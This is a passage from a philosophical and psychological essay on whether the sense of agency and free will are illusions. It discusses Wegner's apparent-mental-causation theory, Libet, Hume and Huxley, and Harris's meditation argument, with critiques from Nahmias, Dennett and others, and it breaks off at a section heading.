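# Are the sense of agency and free will real, or illusions produced by observing our own actions?

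## What is being asked, and the terms it depends on

The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who performs an action and thereby causes its effects. Free will is the control over one's choices that makes them one's own. Most people assume that they have both, and that the sense of agency is good evidence of free will. Philosophers have argued about free will since Plato, and since the 1980s psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it with experiments. Some have compared the timing of decisions with that of brain activity, and others have led people to feel a little control over movements that somebody else made. Several of them have concluded that the feeling of choosing is an illusion, which can mean several different things.

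### The act and the experience

Suppose a woman at her desk decides to pick up a cup of coffee, an example the John Templeton Foundation (2020) uses to introduce free will. Areas of her cortex send a command to the motor neurons, which drive the muscles of her arm, and her hand travels to the cup and closes on it. She also has an experience of acting. It seems to her that she chose to reach, that the choice moved her arm, and that she could have left the cup alone.

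An action and the experience of doing it usually occur together, so people rarely have reason to tell them apart, but illness can separate them. People with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, may find one hand grasping at nearby objects and feel that they are not causing the movement. Some people with psychosis make the opposite error and feel that they control events they have no influence over. For this reason, the entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the fact of agency (who did what) from the sense of agency (what doing it was like), and both from any judgement the person then makes about who did it.

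Agency itself is the capacity to act for goals or reasons. Most philosophers of action explain it through intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and, without meaning to, alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is also her action because it is the same event as, or a result of, something she did intentionally. On the standard theory, an event's causes make it intentional. A woman reaches for a cup intentionally if her desire for coffee, her belief that the cup holds some and her intention to drink it cause the movement in the right way.

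The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like one the philosopher Donald Davidson described. A climber intends to rid himself of the man on his rope by loosening his grip, and the intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to define the condition, and a minority reject the causal theory altogether. But if the theory is right, a proof that intentions never cause movements would show that agency is not real and that the feeling of it is mistaken.

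Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, distinguish a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling is an automatic sense of being the source of a movement, and it needs no concepts or reflection. The judgement is a belief about who made the movement, and it can draw on anything the person knows, including that nobody else was in the room. The woman has the feeling while she reaches, probably without noticing it. If she later finds the cup empty and concludes that she must have drunk the coffee, she has the judgement without the feeling.

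Conscious will is a narrower term. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, in his 2002 book *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, used it for the experience of consciously causing one's own action. Ordinary speakers use "will" for the power to cause an action, not the experience of causing it, and Sharlow, in *Yes, We Have Conscious Will*, objects that Wegner's usage conflates the two. A person can sensibly report that she willed herself out of a chair and also felt herself willing it. Wegner did have a separate term, "empirical will", for the actual causal link between a person's thoughts and actions, and he accepted that this link is real. The distinction matters because proving that the experience misleads would not by itself prove that the power is missing.

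### Intentions, free will and determinism

A proximal intention is an intention to act now, and a distal intention is an intention to act later. The woman may form a distal intention at nine o'clock to have coffee at eleven, and a proximal intention at eleven to reach for the cup. *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (Nahmias, 2005) points out that people often act on distal intentions alone. Someone who decides to get a beer can walk to the fridge, open the door and grip the bottle without a conscious intention before each step, and still feel like the author of the trip. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie adds a third level, motor intentions, which specify the movement in detail as it unfolds and which people are seldom aware of.

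The distinction matters because experiments on the timing of decisions mostly concern proximal intentions. Even if being conscious of an intention to act now makes no difference to the movement, the deliberation at nine o'clock might still have determined whether the person reached at all at eleven.

Free will is harder to define without taking sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) defines it as a significant kind of control over one's actions, and philosophers dispute whether that control requires the freedom to do otherwise or a power of self-determination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from a capacity, unique to persons, to control their actions, and leaves open whether it involves a special faculty called the will. According to Lumen Learning's *Freedom of the Will*, an open textbook, most philosophers now writing on the subject mean the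 control a person needs to deserve praise or blame. These definitions are compatible, but they do not specify whether control has to be conscious.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including choices, so that at any moment only one future is physically possible. Sharlow recalls the mathematician Laplace's image of a being who, knowing the complete present state of the universe, could know its whole future. The claim that nobody acts freely is a further conclusion, though people often take it to be part of what "determinism" means. Compatibilists reject that conclusion because they hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true.

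Epiphenomenalism is a different thesis. It holds that brain events cause conscious experiences, which themselves cause nothing. Thomas Huxley, who held this view, compared conscious experiences in 1874 to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. Epiphenomenalists can still explain why actions regularly follow decisions. One brain event could produce both the woman's experience of deciding and the movement of her arm, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and the storm that follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), an argument about experiences such as pains and tastes may not carry over to beliefs and desires, or the reverse. So someone could hold that the feeling of agency causes nothing but that the intention still causes the action.

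A more specific version of epiphenomenalism depends on how the brain is organised. In *When consciousness matters*, Nahmias (2002) calls it "modular epiphenomenalism" and reads Wegner as suggesting it. On this view, one brain system produces action, and a separate system produces the experience of will by interpreting the behaviour without causing it. The traditional argument for epiphenomenalism is that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause, so a non-physical experience has nothing to contribute. That argument would apply to any brain, however its parts connect, but the modular version could turn out false if anatomists and physiologists found that the system behind conscious intentions feeds into the system behind movement.

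### Four claims that go by one name

Writers who call agency an illusion may be making any of four claims.

- Claim A: actions start in the brain before the person is aware of deciding.
- Claim B: the feeling of agency comes from an inference that people make, without noticing, by observing their own thoughts and actions.
- Claim C: conscious states do not cause actions.
- Claim D: nobody has free will.

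Each step down this list needs its own premise, although the steps are easy to take and can feel like a single argument.

Claim A concerns timing. Its best-known support is an experiment by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. As Wegner (2003) describes it in *Mind's Best Trick*, a brain signal called the readiness potential came first, followed by reported awareness of intending to move, and then the movement. Even if that order holds for every action, it would show only when awareness arrives. Claim B is about where the feeling of agency comes from. An experience can come late and still have a direct source in the body or brain. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, the hand pulls back before the pain arrives, yet nobody thinks that people work out that they are in pain by watching their hand.

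Late awareness also does not establish claim C, that consciousness has no effect on what we do. The woman's hand may start moving towards the cup before she is aware of deciding anything. Halfway there she notices that the cup is her colleague's and stops, or remembers that the coffee is hot and takes the handle instead of the rim. If her conscious intention stopped or redirected the hand, it affected what she did, although it did not start the movement. Whether conscious intentions in fact have this influence has to be tested by experiment, and an early brain signal does not settle it.

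Claim B could be true and claim C false, because an inference can reach the right answer. In Sharlow's example, someone sees broken glass and tyre marks in the road and correctly concludes that there has been an accident, without having seen the crash. Likewise, if the woman's sense that her decision moved her arm is an inference she made quickly and without noticing, her decision may still have moved her arm. Learning that an experience is inferred is a reason to check it, but Nahmias points out that to show it is illusory, one has to show that the inference's conclusion is systematically mistaken.

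The step from claim C to claim D, the most tempting one, relies on the premise that free will requires conscious states to make a difference. That premise is about what free will is, so brain recordings cannot establish it. Davidson discussed a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste without being aware of the attitudes behind the act. He thought the cook acts intentionally as long as the cook would have reasoned that way had he been aware of them. If free will is control in the light of reasons, a philosopher could say that the cook has it, and could still say so if all action were like the cook's, though few philosophers would accept that all action is like that. Sharlow thinks that Wegner's thesis threatens us more than determinism does, because a person whose choices Laplace's being could predict is still a conscious doer, whereas a person whose conscious choices do nothing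 is not. Anyone who agrees will move quickly from C to D.

Claim D does not imply the other three claims either. Someone may believe that determinism is true and that free will requires an open future, and so accept claim D, but still hold that the woman's conscious decision caused her to reach. The decision would be one link in a causal chain that the past had already fixed.

### Three meanings of "illusion"

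The word "illusion" is also ambiguous. In its strongest sense, it means the thing does not exist, as when someone hallucinates a visitor in an empty room. If the sense of agency is an illusion in this way, there are no agents and no intentions. Nahmias reads Wegner as leaning towards this view when Wegner recommends speaking of "virtual agency".

In another sense of "illusion", the thing exists but not as it appears. Nahmias uses the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines are real but the difference in length is not, and most people still see the difference after learning this. To show that the sense of agency is an illusion in this sense, a critic has to say what features the experience attributes to action and then show that action lacks them. If acting feels like the intervention of an immaterial self that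 stands outside ordinary causes, then the experience is mistaken if physicalism is true, and no experiment is needed to show that. If it only feels as though one's intention had something to do with the movement, it is much harder to show that the experience is mistaken. Nahmias doubts that ordinary experience includes the feeling of an immaterial self, and notes that neither Wegner nor anyone else had adequately studied whether it does.

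He also excludes two things that people often call illusions. The first is an incomplete experience, such as seeing one billiard ball strike another without seeing the molecules. The woman does not experience the nerve signals between her decision and her fingers, but this gap adds nothing false to her experience. The second is a false theory, such as the belief that a soul pushes the body around. Good arguments can persuade someone to give up a theory, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal whatever one believes.

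In the weakest sense, "illusion" means only that the feeling is sometimes wrong. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the anarchic hand shows that an action can occur without the feeling of doing it. This does not mean that the feeling is always or even often wrong. A hologram can make someone see an orange that is not there, but oranges still cause most sightings of oranges. Sharlow observes that Wegner grants that the feeling of will often indicates mental causes correctly, and suggests that it resembles a "half-accurate perception" more than an illusion.

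Wegner's own statements vary across these meanings. Nahmias quotes him concluding that our sense of being conscious agents is "technically wrong all the time", and writing three years later that his work had "left in peace" the question of whether thought causes action. In *The self is virtual, the will is not illusory*, Ainslie (2004) grants that the sense of owning one's actions may be virtual or even illusory, but denies that the will is illusory.

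There are four main positions on these claims. Wegner and his followers hold that people feel they caused an action when a fitting thought came just before it and no other cause was apparent, so the feeling is not a direct sign of what caused the action. A second group, drawing on introspection and meditation, reports that close attention to experience reveals thoughts, urges and movements but no inner chooser behind them. A third group treats the sense of agency as a measurement of who caused what, which is useful because it is usually right, but which goes wrong in ways an experimenter can predict. A fourth group, many of them compatibilists, defends agency and free will as real capacities. They hold that people do act for reasons and control their choices, even if the feeling of acting is an imperfect guide to how they do it.

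## The view that conscious will is an inference, not a cause

The idea that people only infer a link between their thoughts and their actions goes back to David Hume, who argued for it in 1739. Thomas Huxley's 1874 essay is the best-known statement of the idea that conscious experience has no effect on the body. Wegner drew on both men.

### Hume and Huxley

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that nobody ever perceives one thing causing another. Someone watching billiards sees one ball hit another and the second ball roll away, but she does not see a power pass between them. She has watched this happen many times, so she expects the second ball to move and takes the collision to be the cause. Some writers thought the will was an exception, because we feel a power in our own minds when we act. Hume replied that the will "has no more a discoverable connexion with its effects, than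 any material cause". *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) quotes this reply. On Hume's view, a woman who decides to raise her arm knows that it will rise only because it has risen after such decisions before.

Hume's argument supports claim B, that the feeling of agency comes from an inference. If we learn about our own causal powers the way we learn about billiard balls, we can be wrong about them in the same way. The argument does not support claim C, that conscious states do not cause actions, because it applies to every cause. Nahmias finds it ironic that Wegner enlisted Hume, since a consistent follower of Hume would have no more reason to doubt that intentions move arms than to doubt that billiard balls move one another.

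Huxley held that conscious will does not cause action. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he started from the seventeenth-century discovery that the living body works in some respects as a mechanism. He concluded that an animal's consciousness is a by-product of that mechanism and has no more influence on it than a steam whistle has on a locomotive. The Spectator noted that November that Huxley expressly extended this to human beings. On his account, volition is an emotion that indicates physical changes but does not cause them.

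Huxley called people "conscious automata" but still said that they have free will in the only intelligible sense, because in many respects they can do as they like. If he was right about the steam whistle, though, "doing as we like" can mean only that our actions match our wishes, not that our wishes cause them.

### Apparent mental causation

Wegner's theory describes how the match between wishes and actions could produce a feeling of control. Suppose one unconscious process in the woman's brain produces the conscious thought of picking up her cup, and another produces the movement of her arm. The processes may or may not influence each other, but she is aware of neither. She is aware of the thought and then of the movement, and she infers, without realizing it, that the thought caused the movement. According to Wegner and Wheatley, this gives her the experience of conscious will, whether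 or not the inference is correct.

A single hidden cause could produce both the thought of reaching and the reach, as with the falling barometer and the storm. The woman could not discover this by attending to her experience, because it would seem the same to her if the thought had caused the reach.

Wegner and Wheatley also relied on a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people have no special knowledge of how their own minds work. Someone who multiplies three by six is aware of the answer but cannot observe how her mind produced it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own behaviour by applying general theories about why people do things.

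To show what the inference would need, Wegner and Wheatley imagine someone in a park on a windless day who gets the idea that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. She looks away, looks back and has the same idea, and the branch moves again. She would probably begin to feel that she was moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think we are all in this position with our own arms and legs, because we get ideas of what they are going to do and then they do it.

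The feeling depends on three requirements, which Wegner and Wheatley call priority, consistency and exclusivity. The thought has to come before the action, at a suitable interval. If the branch moved before she thought of it, she would take her thought for a perception or a memory. The thought also has to fit what happens. If she thought of the branch and a nearby chicken dropped to its knees instead, she would see no connection. And no other cause can be apparent. If she noticed a lumberjack pulling on the branch, she would think he had moved it.

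They took these principles from research on how people perceive causes in the outside world. The psychologist Albert Michotte had shown that when one moving object reaches another and the second immediately starts moving, people see the first launch the second. If the second object starts moving too late or too early, the impression disappears.

The suitable interval between thought and action is less clear. Wegner and Wheatley suggested an upper limit of about three seconds, roughly how long people see an ambiguous figure one way before it flips. They also considered thirty seconds, about how long a person can keep something in mind without rehearsing it. Either limit oddly implies that a person who thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, and does so days later without having thought of it again, would not feel that she willed it.

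In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner applied the principles to older findings. People think about succeeding more often than about failing, so by the consistency principle they should feel more responsible for successes. In line with this, people who guess correctly early in a run of chance events come to believe that they have some control over them. Depressed people, who think less often of success, are less prone to this mistake. The exclusivity principle could explain why many hypnotised people feel that their arms are moving by themselves, since they can attribute the movement to the hypnotist. The theory can accommodate these findings but did not predict them, because they were all published before it.

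Wegner thought the feeling of conscious will was still useful. He compared it to a ship's compass, which the pilot consults but which does not steer the ship. The feeling helps a person tell the lights she switched on from those that came on by themselves, so she can remember what she did, learn from it, and feel guilty or proud about it.

### Where the feeling and the action come apart

Much of Wegner's evidence consists of cases in which people act without the feeling of acting, or have the feeling without the action.

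Table-turning was a craze of the mid-nineteenth century. A group sat around a light table with their hands on it, often expecting spirits to move it. After a while the table would often start to turn, and sometimes it travelled around the room, though the sitters said they were not pushing. The physicist Michael Faraday tested this in 1853. The Spectator reported that he first found that the material the sitters were trying to turn made no difference, then mounted a light lever on the table to show whether the hands or the table moved first. The sitters' hands were moving the table. In a letter to the Times on 28 June, Faraday complained that people would sooner credit the devil than suspend their judgment, and he blamed their education.

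Wegner's theory explains the sitters' mistake fairly well. They thought of the table moving before it moved, and the thought matched the movement. But each sitter could also credit the movement to the other hands on the table, or to the spirits many of them believed were in the room.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the motor cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The stimulation set off movements that looked complex and voluntary, but the patients commonly said that they had not made the movements and that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them. Wegner argued that this makes sense only if the experience of will is added to voluntary action and does not cause it.

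That conclusion is too strong. Penfield's patients were right that the electrode, and not a decision of theirs, had caused the movement. Their reports fit equally well with the view that an intention normally causes both a movement and the feeling of making it, and that here there was no intention. Nahmias similarly argues that people who act automatically, without a conscious intention, are not mistaken when they feel that no conscious intention of theirs caused the action. The table-turners were mistaken, but about whether their own muscles were moving the table.

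People also commonly feel that they cause or can control things when they do not. They press a lift button that does nothing and feel that they have called the lift, or throw dice in a special way to get a six. In Wegner and Wheatley's I Spy experiment, people felt that they had to some extent intended a computer mouse movement that a partner had secretly forced. In a 1992 study by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, participants chose whether to move their left or right index finger while a magnetic pulse stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain. When they responded quickly, they markedly favoured the finger on the side opposite the pulse, but they still felt that they were choosing freely. Wegner and Wheatley call this result only suggestive, because the experimenters did not describe in detail how they assessed the feeling of choosing.

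### James's case against a decision stage

The cognitive neuroscientist Tom James, of Indiana University, reached a conclusion close to Huxley's without relying on mistakes like these. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in 2026, he argues against what psychologists call the sandwich model, in which the brain first perceives, then decides, then acts, and the decision causes the action. James thinks the brain's sensory and motor processes continually influence one another, with no separate decision stage between them.

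James defines a decision as a private experience and a choice as an act that others can observe. He argues that the same neural activity causes both. When someone steps on a sharp object and screams, on James's account, the activity in her nerves produces both the scream and the pain. The pain contributes nothing to the scream, although we would naturally say that she screamed because it hurt. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Moving part of an object changes its centre of gravity, but nobody can move the centre of gravity first and have the object follow. James thinks that a decision, like a centre of gravity, is a description of physical events and cannot cause one.

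If nothing in the brain decides, we need another explanation for why behaviour looks as though something does. James's example is a robot that Rolf Pfeifer and Paul Verschure described in 1992. It had a few simple reflexes, such as turning towards a target when it sensed one, and backing up and turning away when it hit something. In an ordinary environment it found its way about but did not follow walls. When most of the targets were in alcoves along the walls, it began to follow the walls, although nobody had programmed it to. An observer might well think it had a strategy. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, James adds that a controller in the brain would explain nothing, because it would need another controller inside it, and so on without end.

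James did no experiments for the article, as Nield (2026) notes in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*. The robot shows that behaviour can look strategic when no part of the system makes decisions, but not that human behaviour comes about this way.

The argument against decisions as causes rests mostly on James's premise that decisions are non-physical. He says that anyone who accepts a physical account of the world must therefore deny that they cause movements. But many people who accept such an account think that the woman's decision to reach for her cup is an event in her brain. If so, it can be one of the physical causes of her reaching, even if no single brain region is responsible for it. Another of James's analogies can support this reply. He says it is a mistake to claim that a university caused the police to break up a protest, because it was the university's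 president who called them. But the president was acting for the university, so the claim roughly describes a real cause.

James also limits his argument to relatively simple decisions and sets aside tasks that need long reasoning or problem solving. It doesn't cover, for example, a decision about changing jobs that takes someone a month.

### From "sometimes wrong" to "never a cause"

Critics objected that Wegner's list of errors does not show that the feeling of will is always mistaken. He replied that a single error is enough to refute the view that the feeling is a direct reading of an action's cause, since a direct reading could never be wrong. If it were a direct reading only sometimes, he argued, the mind would need one system for genuine willing, another for the illusory kind, and a third to switch between them. He thought it simpler to suppose that one system produces actions and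 a separate one estimates who produced them, usually correctly.

This is a reasonable but inconclusive argument for claim B. Occasional errors do not prove that a reading is indirect, since a fuel gauge responds to the fuel in the tank and still sometimes sticks. The argument does not support claim C, because an estimate that is usually correct must usually be an estimate of something real.

Nahmias explains why the exceptions don't rule out intentions as causes of action. A person whose arm is under anaesthetic may intend to move it and fail, so something can block an intention. A basketball player's arm goes up and down as he dribbles, without a conscious intention before each bounce, so arm movements can have other causes. Neither case shows what happens when someone intends to move her arm and it moves.

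Nahmias says that scientists could establish claim C only by showing that the brain processes behind conscious intentions do not influence the processes that produce behaviour. Wegner's diagram of his theory shows actual causal paths from unconscious causes to the thought and to the action, but only an apparent path from the thought to the action. Wegner had no neurobiological evidence for leaving out an actual path there. He cited Penfield's work as a sign that separate systems produce intentions and movements, but separate systems can still affect each other.

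Nahmias thinks that such a disconnection is unlikely, and cites work by the neurobiologist Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues at Duke University. They recorded monkeys' brain activity while the animals moved a joystick, and used a computer to turn that activity into the corresponding movements. The monkeys learned that they could leave the joystick alone and let the computer produce the movements. If they were forming conscious intentions, the brain processes involved evidently had effects. But the experiment cannot show that the monkeys were conscious of their intentions, or that being conscious of them made a difference. An unconscious plan to move might have driven the computer just as well.

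Nahmias also doubts that the three principles fully explain the feeling. He cites Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost the sense of where her limbs were and learned to move again by watching herself. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them, and were their only apparent cause, yet she no longer had a normal sense of agency and described herself as disembodied. So the feeling seems to depend on signals from the body as well.

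Wegner's "helping hands" experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants looked in a mirror and saw another person's arms placed to look like their own. If they heard an instruction just before the arms carried it out, they reported more control over the movement, but their average rating rose only about one point on a seven-point scale and stayed below three. They felt a little more involved but did not feel that they had made the movement.

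A thought just before the action does not always seem necessary for the feeling of authorship. Someone can fetch a beer without a conscious intention before each step and still feel like the author of the trip. Wegner believed that skilled performers lose some of their sense of authorship. Nahmias disagrees, mainly based on his own experience, and admits that nobody has studied the question properly. But he accepts that priority, consistency and exclusivity contribute to the feeling, because changing them changes what people report.

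### Did Wegner deny that intentions cause actions?

Many philosophers, including Alfred Mele, read Wegner as claiming that conscious intentions are never among the causes of the actions they precede. Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, argues that this is a misreading and attributes it to Wegner's diagram. The diagram shows no actual causal path from thought to action, so it looks like a theory of how actions come about. Marvan takes it to be a theory of how the causes of actions appear to the person who acts.

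Marvan has good evidence that Wegner did not deny that conscious thought can cause action. In 2003 Wegner reprinted the diagram and asked whether it followed that conscious thought does not cause action. "It does not mean this at all," he answered. A year later he wrote that we should all be fairly certain that the mind has a causal relationship to action. Marvan adds that the feeling of willing was never a serious candidate for the cause. Nobody supposes that the feeling of deciding to flip a switch flips it, and if anything mental does, it is the intention.

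Some of Wegner's other statements are harder to fit into this reading. He compared intentions to a car's turn signals, which indicate a turn without causing it, and he wrote that the real causes of human action are unconscious. Marvan admits that Wegner sometimes wrote as if he rejected mental causation, but thinks his explicit denials should take priority. This makes Wegner more consistent, but it treats some of his most memorable sentences as slips.

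Whichever reading is right, the experiments behind the theory vary what people are thinking and record how strongly they feel that they acted. They do not compare what people do with and without a conscious intention. Wegner recommended that comparison. He thought psychologists should treat a conscious thought like any other suspected cause and test whether behaviour changes when the thought is absent.

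## The view from introspection and meditation that there is no inner chooser

Wegner's evidence came mostly from situations in which the feeling of acting misled people. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer with a background in Buddhist meditation, thinks people can reach a conclusion similar to Wegner's without experiments. On his view, anyone who pays close attention while making a choice will notice thoughts and intentions appearing, but never anyone choosing them.

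### Picking a city

Harris asks his audience to think of any city in the world and to watch what happens as they do. He calls this as free a decision as they will ever make, since every city they know is available and nobody is pressuring them. Sloww's *Free Will Thought Experiments* reproduces the exercise in Harris's words.

1. A woman who tries the exercise finds that a few names come to mind, perhaps Paris, New York and Tokyo.
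2. She did not choose which names would come. To choose Paris before it came to mind, she would already have had to be thinking of it.
3. She could not have picked a city that did not come to mind. She knows that Cairo is a city, but if she didn't think of it, it was not one of her options.
4. She is about to settle on Paris, which she loves, and at the last minute she switches to Tokyo. The intention to switch comes to mind just as the names did.
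5. She may explain the switch by saying that she had Japanese food last night. But she cannot say why she remembered the meal, or why it made her want Tokyo and not something new.
6. So she never observes herself producing the names or the intention that settles the choice. She only witnesses them.
7. If she had free will, she would find it in a choice like this one. She does not find it, so she does not have it.

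Harris says that the same thing happens in decisions less trivial than picking a city, such as whom to invite on his podcast, even when he takes as long as he likes. He has reasons for and against each guest, but he has no access to how they are weighed, and at some point he just decides. If he changes his mind because he remembers something from an article as he is about to send the email, he cannot see where that memory came from either.

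The first five steps seem right, and readers can check them for themselves. The argument depends on the assumption in step 7, that a chooser would be visible to the person choosing. Like Wegner, Harris cites psychological research on how badly people judge the reasons for their own choices. This research supports step 5 but makes step 7 harder to believe. If people generally cannot see what causes their choices, someone who looks for the cause and sees nothing has learned very little about what it was.

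Most people who call free will an illusion mean that we feel free but are not. Harris also questions the feeling. In *The Marionette's Lament*, an open letter to Dennett, Harris (2014) grants that most people feel they are the conscious source of their thoughts and actions, but says this feeling disappears if they really pay attention, which he admits is difficult. He therefore calls the illusion of free will "itself an illusion". By 2021 he was arguing on his podcast that there is no experience of free will at all, according to *Sam Harris* (2021), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that traces the argument to his Buddhist practice.

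If Harris is right, the feeling of freedom fades when we attend to it closely, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines keep looking unequal however carefully we look. But close attention can also change an experience. A word repeated fifty times starts to sound like nonsense, though nobody concludes that it never sounded meaningful. The feeling of choosing might also fade because attention changes it.

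### Watching intentions arise

Buddhist insight meditation trains the kind of attention that Harris asks for. The meditation teacher Daniel Ingram describes each sensation as arising and vanishing before the next one comes in *The Three Characteristics*, a chapter of his book *Mastering the Core Teachings of the Buddha*. He tells meditators to notice that sensations, "even the intentions to do things", arise by themselves from natural causes. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this instruction in *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, part of a series of essays he wrote in 2024.

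A meditator with an itchy nose might notice the itch, then a wish to scratch, then an intention to move her hand, each following from the one before. With practice, the intention may seem less like an order she gave and more like another event in the series.

Ingram's conclusion is narrower than the term "no-self" suggests. He says that reality lacks a "permanent, separate, independent, acausal, autonomous self", meaning one that starts things without being caused to. He does not deny that the physical and mental parts people call "me" exist and work in the ordinary way. The Buddhist monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu is more cautious. In Access to Insight's *Selves & Not-self*, he says that the Buddha explicitly put aside the question of whether there is a self. Other Buddhist texts are closer to Harris's view. One that the Burmese monk Mahasi Sayadaw quoted denies that there is any self able to control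 things or give orders.

In *A non-mystical explanation of "no-self"* (2020), Kaj Sotala explains what meditators might be noticing. He suggests looking at an object and trying to notice the sensation of being the one looking. When he does this with a plant, he finds the sight of the plant and a pattern of tension behind his eyes that feels like "me". He guesses that one brain process represents the plant, another represents the tension, and a third labels the tension as his location.

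Sotala compares the label to the "YOU ARE HERE" mark on a map. The mark is useful, but someone who thought she was inside the red ink, looking out at the rest of the map, would have misunderstood it. He thinks most of us make this mistake when we take the sensation behind our eyes to be the one doing the looking. We need the label to plan, just as a route-finding program needs a starting point. So thinking hard about no-self tends to strengthen the sense of self, which may be why meditation teachers warn that nobody can experience no-self by reasoning about it.

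The exercise is about an observer, while Sotala's doubts about a decider come from theory. He relies on models of the mind in which different subsystems have control at different times and none has it permanently. If those models are right, no single part of the brain makes all of a person's decisions. That doesn't imply that the person makes no decisions, and neither does James's case against a decision stage.

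### Why there seems to be a chooser

If there is no chooser, we need to explain why nearly everyone thinks there is one. Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain learns to predict whatever it encounters, including other people. Someone watching a woman drink her coffee is a little surprised by the exact movements of her hand, but not by the fact that she ends up drinking it. The observer's brain therefore treats her as a source of unpredictable behaviour that tends towards certain results. Byrnes calls this apparent built-in unpredictability "vitalistic force", and he thinks we describe the results it tends towards as what the person wants.

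The brain also has to predict its own activity, and it does so in the same way. The woman cannot tell which thought will come next, but her thoughts tend to lead to things like getting coffee. Byrnes argues that her brain therefore represents them as the work of an entity with a force and wants of its own, which he calls the Active Self. Because this entity is represented as inherently unpredictable, its decisions have no further cause within the model.

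Byrnes thinks this is why learning the causes of our desires can feel like a threat. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last essay in the series, he imagines telling someone that she wants food only because her empty stomach has released the hormone ghrelin, which acts on her brain. She may feel that she doesn't really want food and that ghrelin is controlling her. She would probably mind more if he explained her love of justice the same way.

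People also do not attribute everything the brain does to the Active Self. Someone lying in bed may say that he wants to get up but the pillow is too soft. Byrnes thinks both impulses come from the same brain. But the thought of getting up is a thought about himself, so it seems to come from him, whereas the urge to stay in bed seems like an outside force working against him.

If Byrnes is right, the intuition that we are uncaused choosers is not evidence that we are. His theory also challenges Harris's argument that the woman was not in control of her choice because it had causes she could not see. That inference may be tempting only because we picture the chooser as uncaused, a picture Byrnes thinks is false.

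Byrnes applies the theory to what the researcher Martin called "persistent non-symbolic experience", a neutral name for the lasting states that people call awakening or enlightenment. He proposes that people in these states have lost the concept of the Active Self. Thoughts still arise and motivate them, but no longer seem to come from a chooser. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, a blog post about the series, compares the change to an ambiguous drawing of a staircase flipping from right side up to upside down. Such a flip could explain why some traditions describe awakening as happening in an instant.

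Some of the people Martin studied who said they had no sense of agency or ability to make decisions had demanding jobs, including a young professor and a senior executive. Byrnes uses an imaginary conversation to explain why losing the inner chooser sounds as if it should leave a person unable to do anything. Julius Caesar believes that Jupiter makes lightning. A time traveller says that Jupiter does not make lightning where he comes from, and Caesar concludes that there is no lightning there, because in his model less activity from Jupiter means less lightning. The time traveller means only that something else causes it.

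Someone who believes that the Active Self produces all deliberate behaviour will expect a person without one to lie around doing nothing. But if the Active Self is only the brain's explanation of deliberate behaviour, the behaviour can continue without it, just as lightning continues when people stop believing that Jupiter causes it. The comparison shows only that this is possible, and losing the concept could still have effects. Byrnes thinks it does change people, for instance by making them less anxious. He has "pretty low confidence" in his views on awakening, having meditated for only a few hours in his life.

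### Does failing to find a chooser show that there is none?

Caesar was right that there was lightning but wrong that Jupiter caused it. Whether the woman chose Tokyo depends on whether "chooser" means the mental process that produced the thought of Tokyo or, like Jupiter, something that was supposed to be behind the process.

Dennett takes the second view. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) objects to Harris's remark that he, as the conscious witness of his experience, no more initiates events in his prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, than he causes his heart to beat. Dennett replies that the prefrontal cortex is part of Harris, and that the remark becomes obviously false if we replace "the conscious witness" with "my brain".

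On this view, the woman did choose Tokyo, because choosing consists of remembering cities, comparing them and settling on one. Expecting to find the chooser among her thoughts would be a mistake, like watching all eleven players and complaining of not having seen the team.

Harris thinks Dennett has changed the subject. People feel identical to a certain stream of conscious information, he says, and not to everything that goes on inside their bodies. We are also made of stardust, but we don't feel like stardust. Harris is probably right that many people imagine themselves as a conscious controller behind their thoughts, and his exercise is a good way to make them doubt it. But the woman could have a mistaken picture of how she chooses and still be the one who chose.

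*Book Review*, an online review of Harris's book *Free Will*, also quotes him as saying that the unconscious workings of an immaterial soul would give us no more freedom than the brain's do. Step 2 of his argument implies the same, since no being could choose a thought before having it. Harris concludes that free will is incoherent, but it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that controlling one's choices never required choosing one's thoughts in advance.

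One commenter on the review objects to the evidence from meditation by comparing it to sleep, in which nothing seems to happen at all. The commenter says that regularly sleeping has taught them only that the mind can turn on and off. Perhaps meditators have turned off the part of the mind that chooses, or the part that keeps track of choosing. This seems a fair objection to some techniques. Sotala says that "nondual" methods work by quieting the analytical processes that produce the sense of an observer, which he compares to briefly switching off a hologram projector. The insight meditation Ingram teaches is less like falling asleep, because people examine the hologram closely until they notice flaws in it.

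### Rejecting a thought

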